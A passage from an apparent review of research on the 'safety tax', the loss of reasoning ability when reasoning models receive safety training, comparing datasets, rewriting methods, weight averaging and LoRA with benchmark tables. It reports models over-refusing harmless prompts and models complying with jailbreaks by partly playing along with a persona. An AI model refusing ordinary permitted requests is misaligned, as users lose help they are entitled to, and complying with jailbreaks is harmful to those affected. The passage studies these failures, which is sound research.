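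Unlike InstructGPT, GPT-4 received explicit safety training. OpenAI rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones, and it complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. So substantial safety training can leave exam scores unchanged. How to avoid the tax is less clear from this result, because OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method and may have used replay again. The exam questions also needed much shorter solutions than the problems developers now use to test reasoning models.

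RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy well before RLHF and much less well afterward. Some information about confidence remained, since *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words or numbers was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities.

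### Averaging the old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (September 2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared many remedies on the same model. They gave OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary instruction training and then trained it on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the language model trained on those. They measured the tax relative to the model as it was after instruction training, so that earlier training could not contribute to it.

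As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too. Lin and colleagues tried these remedies:

- stopping the training early
- penalizing changes in the weights
- penalizing changes in the model's outputs
- training with LoRA
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the weights from before and after training

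All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each remedy and compared the resulting trade-off curves. Simple averaging beat nearly all the others. If $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta$ the model after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

A developer can try many values of α without further training. Lin and colleagues recommended 0.2, which by this formula moves the weights only a fifth of the way to the new model. They reported that this reduced the tax without lowering the reward.

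We should expect some benefit from going partway. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and that the loss on old tasks is $\tfrac12 w^2$ and the alignment loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Training on alignment alone moves $w$ from 0 to 1. Going only halfway achieves 75% of the reduction in alignment loss with 25% of the increase in old-task loss. But stopping early would give the same result here, so this example does not explain why averaging did better.

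Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the old and new models rely on partly different features of the input, and the averaged model can use both sets. In their simplified classifier, each model uses $n$ features, $n_o$ of which are common to both, and each feature fails with probability $p$. When the two tasks have the same possible answers, averaging changes the accuracy from $F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)$ to

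$$F_p\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. If the models share no features, this is the accuracy of one model with $2n$ features. If they share all of them, averaging has no benefit. It also has no benefit when the tasks have entirely different answers, because one model's features then say nothing about the other's task.

In a real language model, tasks should have most in common in the early layers, which represent basic properties of words. The researchers tested this by averaging only one third of the network at a time. Averaging the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so part of the tax was not a true trade-off.

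Lin and colleagues then developed a version that uses a different α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate in a test of response quality from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and they noted that their method did not eliminate the tax. Their reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so it is unclear whether the averaged models refused harmful requests as reliably.

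They tested the InstructGPT remedies separately. Averaging gave a much better trade-off than a KL penalty in PPO. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. That text was only about 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have contained few examples of some skills. Such gaps matter less when the aim is to protect reasoning, because a developer can replay mathematics and code directly.

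### Use on reasoning models

Developers have since used replay and KL penalties to train reasoning models, including Solar Open, and other researchers have tested LoRA in safety training for such models.

The evidence on weight averaging is less direct. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged selected layers to restore the safety of chat models after fine-tuning on other tasks. After merging, a Llama 3.1 model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than before the merge, and was less harmful than the original chat model. But here mathematics training had damaged safety, rather than safety training damaging mathematics, and Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared merging, LoRA and data mixing as remedies for the losses caused by safety training, but it also used ordinary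 chat models.

*ReasonAny* (2026) did use a reasoning model. It merged that model with one trained for another purpose, such as safety, by selecting 5% of the weights from each, and tested merged models on both GSM8K and safety. This is a harder problem than Lin and colleagues' averaging, in which one model is the other after further training. A closer test of averaging would combine a reasoning model's weights from before and after safety training at different values of α, and measure reasoning and refusals at each value.

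## The 2025 experiment that named the safety tax

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues tested whether a developer could make a finished reasoning model safe without lowering its reasoning scores. A month earlier, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had reported that this was possible and that some scores rose. Huang and colleagues trained other models on part of the same data, and those models' reasoning scores fell.

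### Two ways to write a refusal

Their main model was s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had made it from Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on about 1,000 worked solutions. Huang and colleagues used SFT to train all its weights on 1,000 safety examples and no reasoning data, for five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 GPUs.

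Huang and colleagues compared two datasets, including DirectRefusal, which they built from the harmful questions and refusals in BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset. DirectRefusal's dataset card lists 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. Every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

The other dataset, SafeChain, has long chains of thought. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the model reasons for several paragraphs about the user's possible motives, the law and how to decline. To make the dataset, Jiang and colleagues had a distilled DeepSeek model (one trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning) answer each of 50,000 prompts five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five answers, then picked one answer at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55%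 of them with harmless requests. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of the examples with harmful requests.

They measured reasoning on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For safety, they gave each model 1,000 unseen BeaverTails prompts and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures are percentages:

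| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The safety scores probably make DirectRefusal look safer than it is, because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, while SafeChain's came from elsewhere. The judge was also strict. One test question asked for "the f word" in Spanish, and the judge classed s1.1's answer, a vulgar verb, as offensive language. The SafeChain version gave an incorrect answer, and the DirectRefusal version refused. Some of the measured safety improvement may therefore come from the models being more reluctant to answer fairly harmless questions. Huang and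 colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

### How reasoning training weakened safety

The rise in harmful answers from the chat model to s1.1 also appears with a different classifier. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested the same two models on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts and found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 50.3%.

Huang and colleagues also tested LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built on the same chat model, which had a harmful rate of 29.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, which had a rate of 50.7%. The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret because researchers disagree about that model's starting point. Huang and colleagues list the same chat model, but Jiang and colleagues list plain Qwen2.5-32B, which has no chat training. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the chat model's 16.7% is the wrong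 baseline for the DeepSeek model.

Across these three models, higher reasoning scores went with more harmful answers, and Huang and colleagues suggested that the two rise together. OpenThinker-32B, a fourth model also produced by SFT on the same chat model, does not fit this pattern. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it did better than s1.1 on both MATH500 and AIME24, but only 27.5% of its answers were harmful, so the choice of reasoning data evidently matters too.

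Cho and colleagues also trained the chat model with RL on mathematics, and its harmful rate rose only to 15.7%. They conclude that this kind of training preserves safety. But their model gained less than 1 point on MATH500, compared with about 10 for s1.1, so the limited rise in its harmful rate may reflect how little its reasoning improved.

Reasoning training does not necessarily erase a model's ability to refuse. Jiang and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 310 harmful requests, and 50.5% of its responses were safe. When they forced it to begin with an empty thought, 99.7% were safe, with no change to the weights. In this model, at least, most of the unsafe behaviour depended on the chain of thought. Latif and colleagues found a far smaller effect, of a few points, when they switched thinking off in Qwen3.

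In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning and safety were more entangled in the activity of safety-critical neurons than in that of control neurons, especially after training on certain patterns of reasoning. This entanglement correlated strongly with forgetting and may explain part of the damage. But a model has not forgotten how to refuse if it refuses almost everything when it starts with an empty thought.

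### How refusals lowered reasoning scores

After DirectRefusal, s1.1 scored below the original chat model on all three benchmarks, so the safety training had apparently undone more than the reasoning training had added. The gap on MATH500 calls for some caution, though, because Cho and colleagues measured 81.6% for the chat model and Huang and colleagues measured 65.2%, while both groups got 91.6% for s1.1. The testing setup can evidently change the same model's score by 16 points.

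Still, a drop from 91.6% to 48.8% within one setup is very large for 10 minutes of training. *s1* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that the chat model had already learned to reason in pretraining and the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 only activated this ability. If so, 1,000 examples of a different habit could plausibly deactivate it. DirectRefusal pairs every prompt with the same six-word thought and includes no harmless requests, so a model could learn from it to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues did not report the length of the models' chains of thought on the mathematics problems, which would have helped to settle this.

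For the other two models, they reported only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 55.6% to 40.4% and LIMO's from 49.5% to 34.8%, and it reduced harmful answers to 6.3% and 1.2%.

The SafeChain results were less consistent. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, while its harmful rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points, and its harmful rate did not improve (29.5% before and 30.5% after). The LIMO result does not fit Huang and colleagues' description of the tax as a trade-off between reasoning and safety.

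### The disagreement with the SafeChain authors

Jiang and colleagues had trained two smaller distilled DeepSeek models on the full SafeChain dataset. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same 40,000 prompts with safe responses from GPT-3.5, which contain no long chain of thought. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Test | Before | GPT-3.5 responses | SafeChain |
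|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 |
| AIME24 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programs) | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 36.4 | 95.2 | 53.4 |

The SafeChain paper concluded that training on its dataset preserves reasoning and may improve it. The evidence that it preserves reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it improves it. The biggest gain was on HumanEval, but training on the GPT-3.5 responses raised that score almost as much while the LiveCodeBench score fell sharply, so better reasoning is an unlikely cause. Both datasets may instead have taught the model to present short programs in a form the grader accepts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AIME24 rose from 16.7% to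 43.3%, but that is a change of eight problems in a single run, and MATH-500 fell by about 3 points.

Huang and colleagues say that their results contradict this paper. However, the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek distilled, 7B and 8B | s1.1, LIMO and DeepSeek distilled, all 32B |
| SafeChain examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
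| Harmless requests | 55% | none |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two groups' results nearly agree for the models that are most alike. Huang and colleagues' DeepSeek model lost almost no reasoning accuracy after training on SafeChain. It belongs to the same family as both of Jiang and colleagues' models and the model that wrote the SafeChain responses. Both groups suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model already writes, an idea that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later developed.

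The comparison with GPT-3.5 also bears on the gradient explanation. Both datasets had the same prompts and the same aim, but training on one cut the LiveCodeBench score by 25 points and training on the other left it unchanged. If refusing harmful requests itself conflicted with reasoning, both should have lowered the score. The form of the responses seems to matter more. But the GPT-3.5 responses also made the model much safer, so this comparison alone cannot rule out a trade-off.

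### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues wrote that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Others have since dropped these qualifications. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause.

One experiment can show that a loss occurs, but not that it is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues tested only one learning rate and did not use replay, and they acknowledged that their findings might not apply to RL. The learning rate is a particular concern because it was five times the rate s1's developers had used to teach reasoning.

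Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, varied some of these choices. On a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, they tried four learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, including Huang and colleagues' 5 × 10⁻⁵. The best was 5 × 10⁻⁶. Higher rates markedly lowered reasoning scores and left the model easier to jailbreak. At the lowest rate, reasoning was slightly better but the model was much less safe.

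The amount of safety data mattered less, and reasoning scores stayed stable with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Adding 100 harmless requests also made little difference to reasoning, but without them the model refused up to 54.7% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test. Those requests were not mathematics or code problems, so adding them did not test replay.

Zhang and colleagues also compared different kinds of refusal on four models. "Short CoT" examples contain a brief thought about why the request is harmful, written by GPT-4o. "No CoT" examples have an empty thought and a fixed refusal, much like DirectRefusal. Both sets included the 100 harmless requests. The table gives average scores on MATH-500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench:

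| Model | Before | Short CoT | No CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen 7B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Llama 8B | 47.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen 32B | 73.5 | 75.3 | 54.4 |

With Short CoT, two models lost no points and the other two lost 3 to 4, which may be partly noise on benchmarks this small. The average success rate of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, fell from 52–63% to 1–13%. Safety can therefore improve a lot without a large loss of reasoning, even with SFT alone and no replay of mathematics or code.

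The fixed refusals sharply lowered the two larger models' scores, but only on some tests. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench but lost less than 2 points on MATH-500. Each model had probably learned to skip its chain of thought, or to format its answers differently, on certain kinds of problem, since a general loss of reasoning ability should have affected both math and coding.

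The 32-billion-parameter model's larger loss in reasoning did not make it safer. After training on fixed refusals, it still gave unsafe responses to 26.7% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 1.3% after training on refusals that included a brief thought.

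## Safety data rewritten by the model itself

The fixed refusals in DirectRefusal and similar datasets are short, and a reasoning model would almost never write them on its own. Several research groups suspect that this mismatch, which they call distribution shift, damages reasoning more than the refusing itself does. A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible responses. If these groups are right, a developer could reduce the safety tax by putting the same refusals into the model's own words.

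### Why unfamiliar text might do more damage

SFT raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example response. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the model's current probability for it. The gradient of that loss with respect to the model's raw score for the token is p − 1. A token with a probability of 0.95 therefore gives a gradient of −0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 gives −0.99, about 20 times as large in magnitude. Text with low probability under the model therefore tends to change the weights more.

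The model's own responses are the opposite extreme. Averaged over everything the model might write, the gradient at the start of training is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Keeping only the safe responses does move the model, but toward things it could already say.

This explains why unfamiliar refusals should change the weights more, but not why the change should affect how the model solves algebra problems. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting grows with KL divergence, which makes such an effect plausible.

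### How DGR rewrites the examples

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026). Their method, DGR, works as follows:

1. Show the model the thought from a safety example and ask for it in the model's own words.
2. Do the same separately for the final answer.
3. Reject any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or contains phrases such as "let me rewrite", which suggest that the model is commenting on the task. Use the original text instead.
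4. Train the model on the result with ordinary SFT.

In one example, the model barely changed DirectRefusal's fixed thought, rewriting it as "For safety, I must not answer this question." It changed the answer more, suggesting several legal online businesses to a user who had asked about selling marijuana.

The main experiment used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the original safety tax experiment. The reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages:

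| s1.1-7B | Reasoning average | MATH500 | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3 |
| After the original DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5 |
| After the rewritten DirectRefusal | 48.7 | 65.6 | 96.3 |

Rewriting prevented about three quarters of the loss. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Training on the rewritten data produced slightly weaker refusals, especially against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the larger model gave 82.0% safe responses with the rewritten data and 91.6% with the original data.

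The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Changing "This is" to "Below is" in one rewriting prompt lowered the smaller model's MATH500 score from 65.6% to 58.2%. The larger model scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on the original data, but Huang and colleagues measured 48.8% for the same model, dataset and learning rate. The tests also cut responses off at 5,000 tokens, so some long solutions may have counted as failures.

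The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues found best for a distilled DeepSeek model. DGR may therefore be repairing damage that a lower learning rate would have avoided.

### What the similarity scores measure

Xie and colleagues ran two further tests to connect the accuracy loss to distribution shift. They first trained s1.1-7B on increasing amounts of the original DirectRefusal data. Accuracy, apparently on MATH500, fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. They then fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the share rewritten by the model from zero to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

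Both tests include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. This gap suggests the results are noisy, though it is much smaller than the effect of rewriting. The first test is also weaker evidence than the second, which changes only the text, because adding examples also adds training steps.

To measure distribution shift, they compared each trained model's answers on MATH-500 with the original model's answers. Two of their four measures count shared words and phrases, and two compare meaning. Like accuracy, similarity fell as they added original data and generally rose with the share of rewritten data.

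This correlation does not show that distribution shift caused the loss. A model that has stopped working through mathematics problems will write different answers than before and get more of them wrong, so similarity and accuracy would fall together whatever the cause. A more informative measure would be the probability the original model assigns to the safety examples. If the hypothesis is right, less probable examples should do more damage at the same learning rate and number of steps.

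The rewriting test is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed the data and reasoning improved. But rewriting also replaced 1,000 copies of one sentence with more varied text, and repetition alone might teach a model to begin every response with that sentence. A different model could paraphrase the refusals to separate the two explanations, since this would add variety without matching the trained model's style.

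### Letting the model write its own refusals

*ThinkSafe* (January 2026), by Lee, Park and colleagues, includes an experiment close to that one, but the model writes new responses rather than rewriting existing examples. The method adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model writes a thought and a refusal, and Meta's classifier Llama Guard removes unsafe responses. Harmless prompts get no added instruction. SFT then pairs the responses with the original prompts, so the model learns to refuse harmful ones without being told to.

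The paper gives a formal reason for using the model's own responses. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution for a prompt and $\alpha$ the probability that its response passes the safety filter. Let $p^+$ be the same distribution restricted to responses that pass. For any target distribution $r$ made up only of passing responses,

$$KL(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + KL(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the smallest change that would make the model safe. If a model responds safely to a prompt 20% of the time, this term is about 1.6. For a harmless prompt whose responses pass 99% of the time, it is about 0.01. The second term is zero when the training data follows the distribution of the model's own safe responses, and positive otherwise.

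Filtering ordinary responses would meet this ideal, but it yields little useful data. SafeChain keeps a prompt only if all five responses to it are safe, so a prompt the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept. Lee and colleagues tried this rule on Qwen3-8B's own responses. Their safety score averages the harmful response rates on three tests with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The score was 19.6% before training, 21.3% with this rule and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. The rule may also explain why SafeChain made other models only moderately safer.

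The added instruction also distorts the data by changing which safe responses the model tends to write. ThinkSafe's data is closer to the original model than a teacher's data only if this distortion is smaller than the mismatch between the teacher and the original model.

Across seven Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, ThinkSafe changed average reasoning scores by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. Some of these models were at little risk of losing reasoning ability. Every safety method in the comparison, including DirectRefusal, raised Qwen3-8B's average and increased its GPQA score by 7 to 11 points. Training on refusals is unlikely to teach graduate science, so the gain probably came from a change in how the model presented its answers. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is a better test. Its average was 67.7% before training, 67.6% after ThinkSafe, and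 between 62.9% and 64.5% after DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1, a third dataset from outside the model. All these runs used LoRA, which may have limited the loss of reasoning ability.

Lee and colleagues then had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, generate training data for each other by the same method. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the DeepSeek model's responses, compared with 0.5 points when trained on its own. Copying a weaker reasoner cannot easily explain the larger drop, because Qwen3-1.7B ended up at about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8%. This is the strongest evidence for the distribution hypothesis, since only the model that generated the data changed. However, the data included responses to harmless prompts, so the damage may not have come from the refusals.

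They also measured how familiar the safety data was before training, using perplexity, which is 1 for text that a model predicts perfectly and rises as the text becomes less likely. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity was 1.55 for ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 for STAR-1, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built from DeepSeek-R1's responses. But the much less familiar data did no more damage. Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.9% before training, 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe. The paper notes that closeness to the original distribution does not determine performance on its own.

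The format of the refusals also mattered when the model wrote them itself. Removing the thoughts from ThinkSafe's refusals lowered the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average reasoning score from 67.6% to 64.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones may destabilize the model's chains of thought.

### How little data refusal needs

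DGR and ThinkSafe both depend on the model already being able to refuse. *R1-ACT* (2025), by In, Kim and colleagues, tested that assumption by asking distilled DeepSeek models to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. These reasoning models did about as well as ordinary chat models, although they usually complied with harmful requests. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to judge each request before responding reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%, with no training.

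Xie and colleagues went further by training s1.1-7B on only 10 examples from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, which was 38.3% before training:

| Dataset | About 1,000 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 89.3 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4 | 88.4 |

They concluded that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This is a reasonable reading, since ten examples could hardly teach it to recognize every kind of harm. But the models also refused many harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety was indiscriminate refusal.

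The paper does not give reasoning scores for these models trained on 10 examples, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning loss they avoided. If a model learns most of its refusals from the first few examples, much of the later training may damage reasoning while adding little safety. The rise in damage between 100 and 600 original examples is consistent with this.

### STAR-1, R1-ACT and RealSafe-R1

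Three earlier datasets, all from 2025, were meant to teach refusal in a form suited to reasoning models. Larger models wrote much of the text in all three.

Wang and colleagues began STAR-1 with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, each with its own written policy. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. It gave 2,368 examples full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while balancing categories and sources.

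R1-ACT uses a shorter, more rigid format. A distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters writes the opening sentence of each thought, which restates the request. GPT-4o adds one sentence on whether the request is harmful. For the 900 harmful requests, a fixed sentence then ends the thought and there is no final answer. The other 100 requests are harmless and have full answers. Examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 in STAR-1 and 1,052 in SafeChain.

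In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 15,000 refusals from DeepSeek-R1, a third of them to jailbreak prompts. They told the model to refuse when it noticed a clear risk, but did not show it detailed policies because it sometimes reasoned its way around them. They argued that training on this data would preserve reasoning because the data stayed within the original distribution. That is plausible for distilled DeepSeek models, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text, but the paper does not compare these refusals with equivalent ones from another source.

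All three groups trained distilled DeepSeek models. The table gives the change in average reasoning score, in percentage points, on each group's own benchmarks:

| Model size | STAR-1 | R1-ACT | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −1.2 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| 7B | −3.0 | −3.1 | −1.0 |
| 8B | −1.1 | +1.7 | −0.8 |
| 14B | −1.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| 32B | +1.3 | not tested | −1.1 |

The RealSafe-R1 column leaves out TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and does not cover mathematics, science or code. The published average includes it and rises for four of the five models. LiveCodeBench scores fell at every model size, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. RealSafe-R1's training data contained no harmless requests, and the 7-billion-parameter version fully refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

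Xie and colleagues found much larger losses when they trained s1.1-7B on two of the same datasets. STAR-1 lowered the model's average reasoning score by 17 points, and R1-ACT lowered it by 37. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher and trained all the weights, whereas In and colleagues used a form of LoRA. The s1.1 models may also lose reasoning ability more easily, because they gained it from so little training.

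Having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety data recovered 21 points for R1-ACT but only 3 for STAR-1, even though a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had written STAR-1. Most of STAR-1's damage to s1.1-7B therefore probably had some cause other than the data coming from another model. After training on either version of STAR-1, s1.1-7B scored close to or below chance on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that many of its answers were unfinished or unreadable.

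Two of these papers also retested the full SafeChain dataset on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and neither reproduced Jiang and colleagues' large gain on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues measured 73.8% both before and after training, and In and colleagues saw the score fall from 77.4% to 64.6%. These results support the view that answer format produced the original gain.

### How long the safety reasoning should be

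The widest comparison of lengths comes from *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which Zhang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026. Besides the brief thoughts and fixed refusals already described, they tested three kinds of long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a checklist of eight harms that GPT-4o filled in. Each training set had 1,000 refusals and 100 harmless requests. The table averages the results for their four models, with reasoning scores and successful attacks in percent:

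| Safety reasoning | Average length in tokens | Reasoning score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special instructions | 566 | 64.0 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RealSafe-R1's instructions | 435 | 65.1 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter instructions | 397 | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 176 | 64.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, brief thought | 155 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
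| Empty thought and fixed refusal | 17 | 56.0 | 31.5 |

Varying the length of the thought between 155 and 566 tokens made little difference to reasoning, but removing it did make a difference, mainly in the two larger models. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages. For example, after training with brief thoughts, the distilled Llama model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 38.6% to 30.1%, a drop of 14 problems out of 166.

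Among the versions of the data that included reasoning, the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote without instructions gave the least protection, even though a classifier had judged every example safe. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to "weak vacillation", in which the model rejects the harmful part of a request but considers playing along with the rest, such as a fictional persona in a jailbreak prompt. Filtering had raised the share of such examples from 33% to 66%. Removing every other risky pattern did not make the trained model safer, but removing this one as well cut the share of successful attacks from 45% to 21%. Longer reasoning evidently gives the model more chances to do this, but the stricter instructions suppressed it without making the reasoning very short.

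These results also count against a simple version of the distribution hypothesis. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and belongs to a different family from all four models, yet training on its brief thoughts lowered reasoning scores by only about 1 point on average. Safety data from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no more harm to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its reasoning average was 58.4% before training and between 58.3% and 60.3% afterward. Unfamiliar wording may matter mostly when training is aggressive or the format leaves out reasoning.

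Results differ on whether training on refusals without reasoning weakens a model's reasoning ability. Such refusals lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning average from 72.6% to 55.8% in an experiment by In and colleagues, while adding their three-step thought kept it at 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues found no loss when they trained the same model on refusals with an empty thought. The two groups used different benchmarks, and on MATH-500 In and colleagues limited solutions to 6,000 tokens, compared with 32,768 for Zhang and colleagues. The training data that In and colleagues used for this comparison also had no harmless requests.

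The studies also disagree about safety. The model that In and colleagues trained on refusals without reasoning complied with only 3.3% of harmful requests, about the same as when the refusals included reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' version was no safer than before training. When Wang and colleagues removed the thoughts from STAR-1, the share of safe responses fell by 36 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 14 in the 7-billion and 5 in the 8-billion. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement, since the R1-ACT settings imply more than 20 times as many updates as the STAR-1 settings. Zhang and colleagues' harmless examples may also matter, because they contained long thoughts. A model trained on that mixture has to recognize a harmful request before it writes anything, and when it fails to, it reasons as usual and may comply.

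Wang and colleagues found the reverse in ordinary chat models, where training on STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses by 10.7 points with the thoughts included and by 14.3 points without them. The best format for refusals therefore depended on whether the model already reasoned before answering.

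## Safety training with low-rank updates

Instead of rewriting the safety data, a developer can limit how training changes the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models on DirectRefusal with LoRA to test whether full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, changes more of the network than refusal requires. It apparently does, although low rank may not be why LoRA protects reasoning.

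### How LoRA limits an update

The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to an original weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where $r$ is the rank. Together they have $r(d+k)$ numbers to train. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1, that is 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 in the original matrix. A rank-1 update measures how far the layer's input points along one direction, then adds a proportional amount of one fixed output vector. This might be enough for refusal if a single direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

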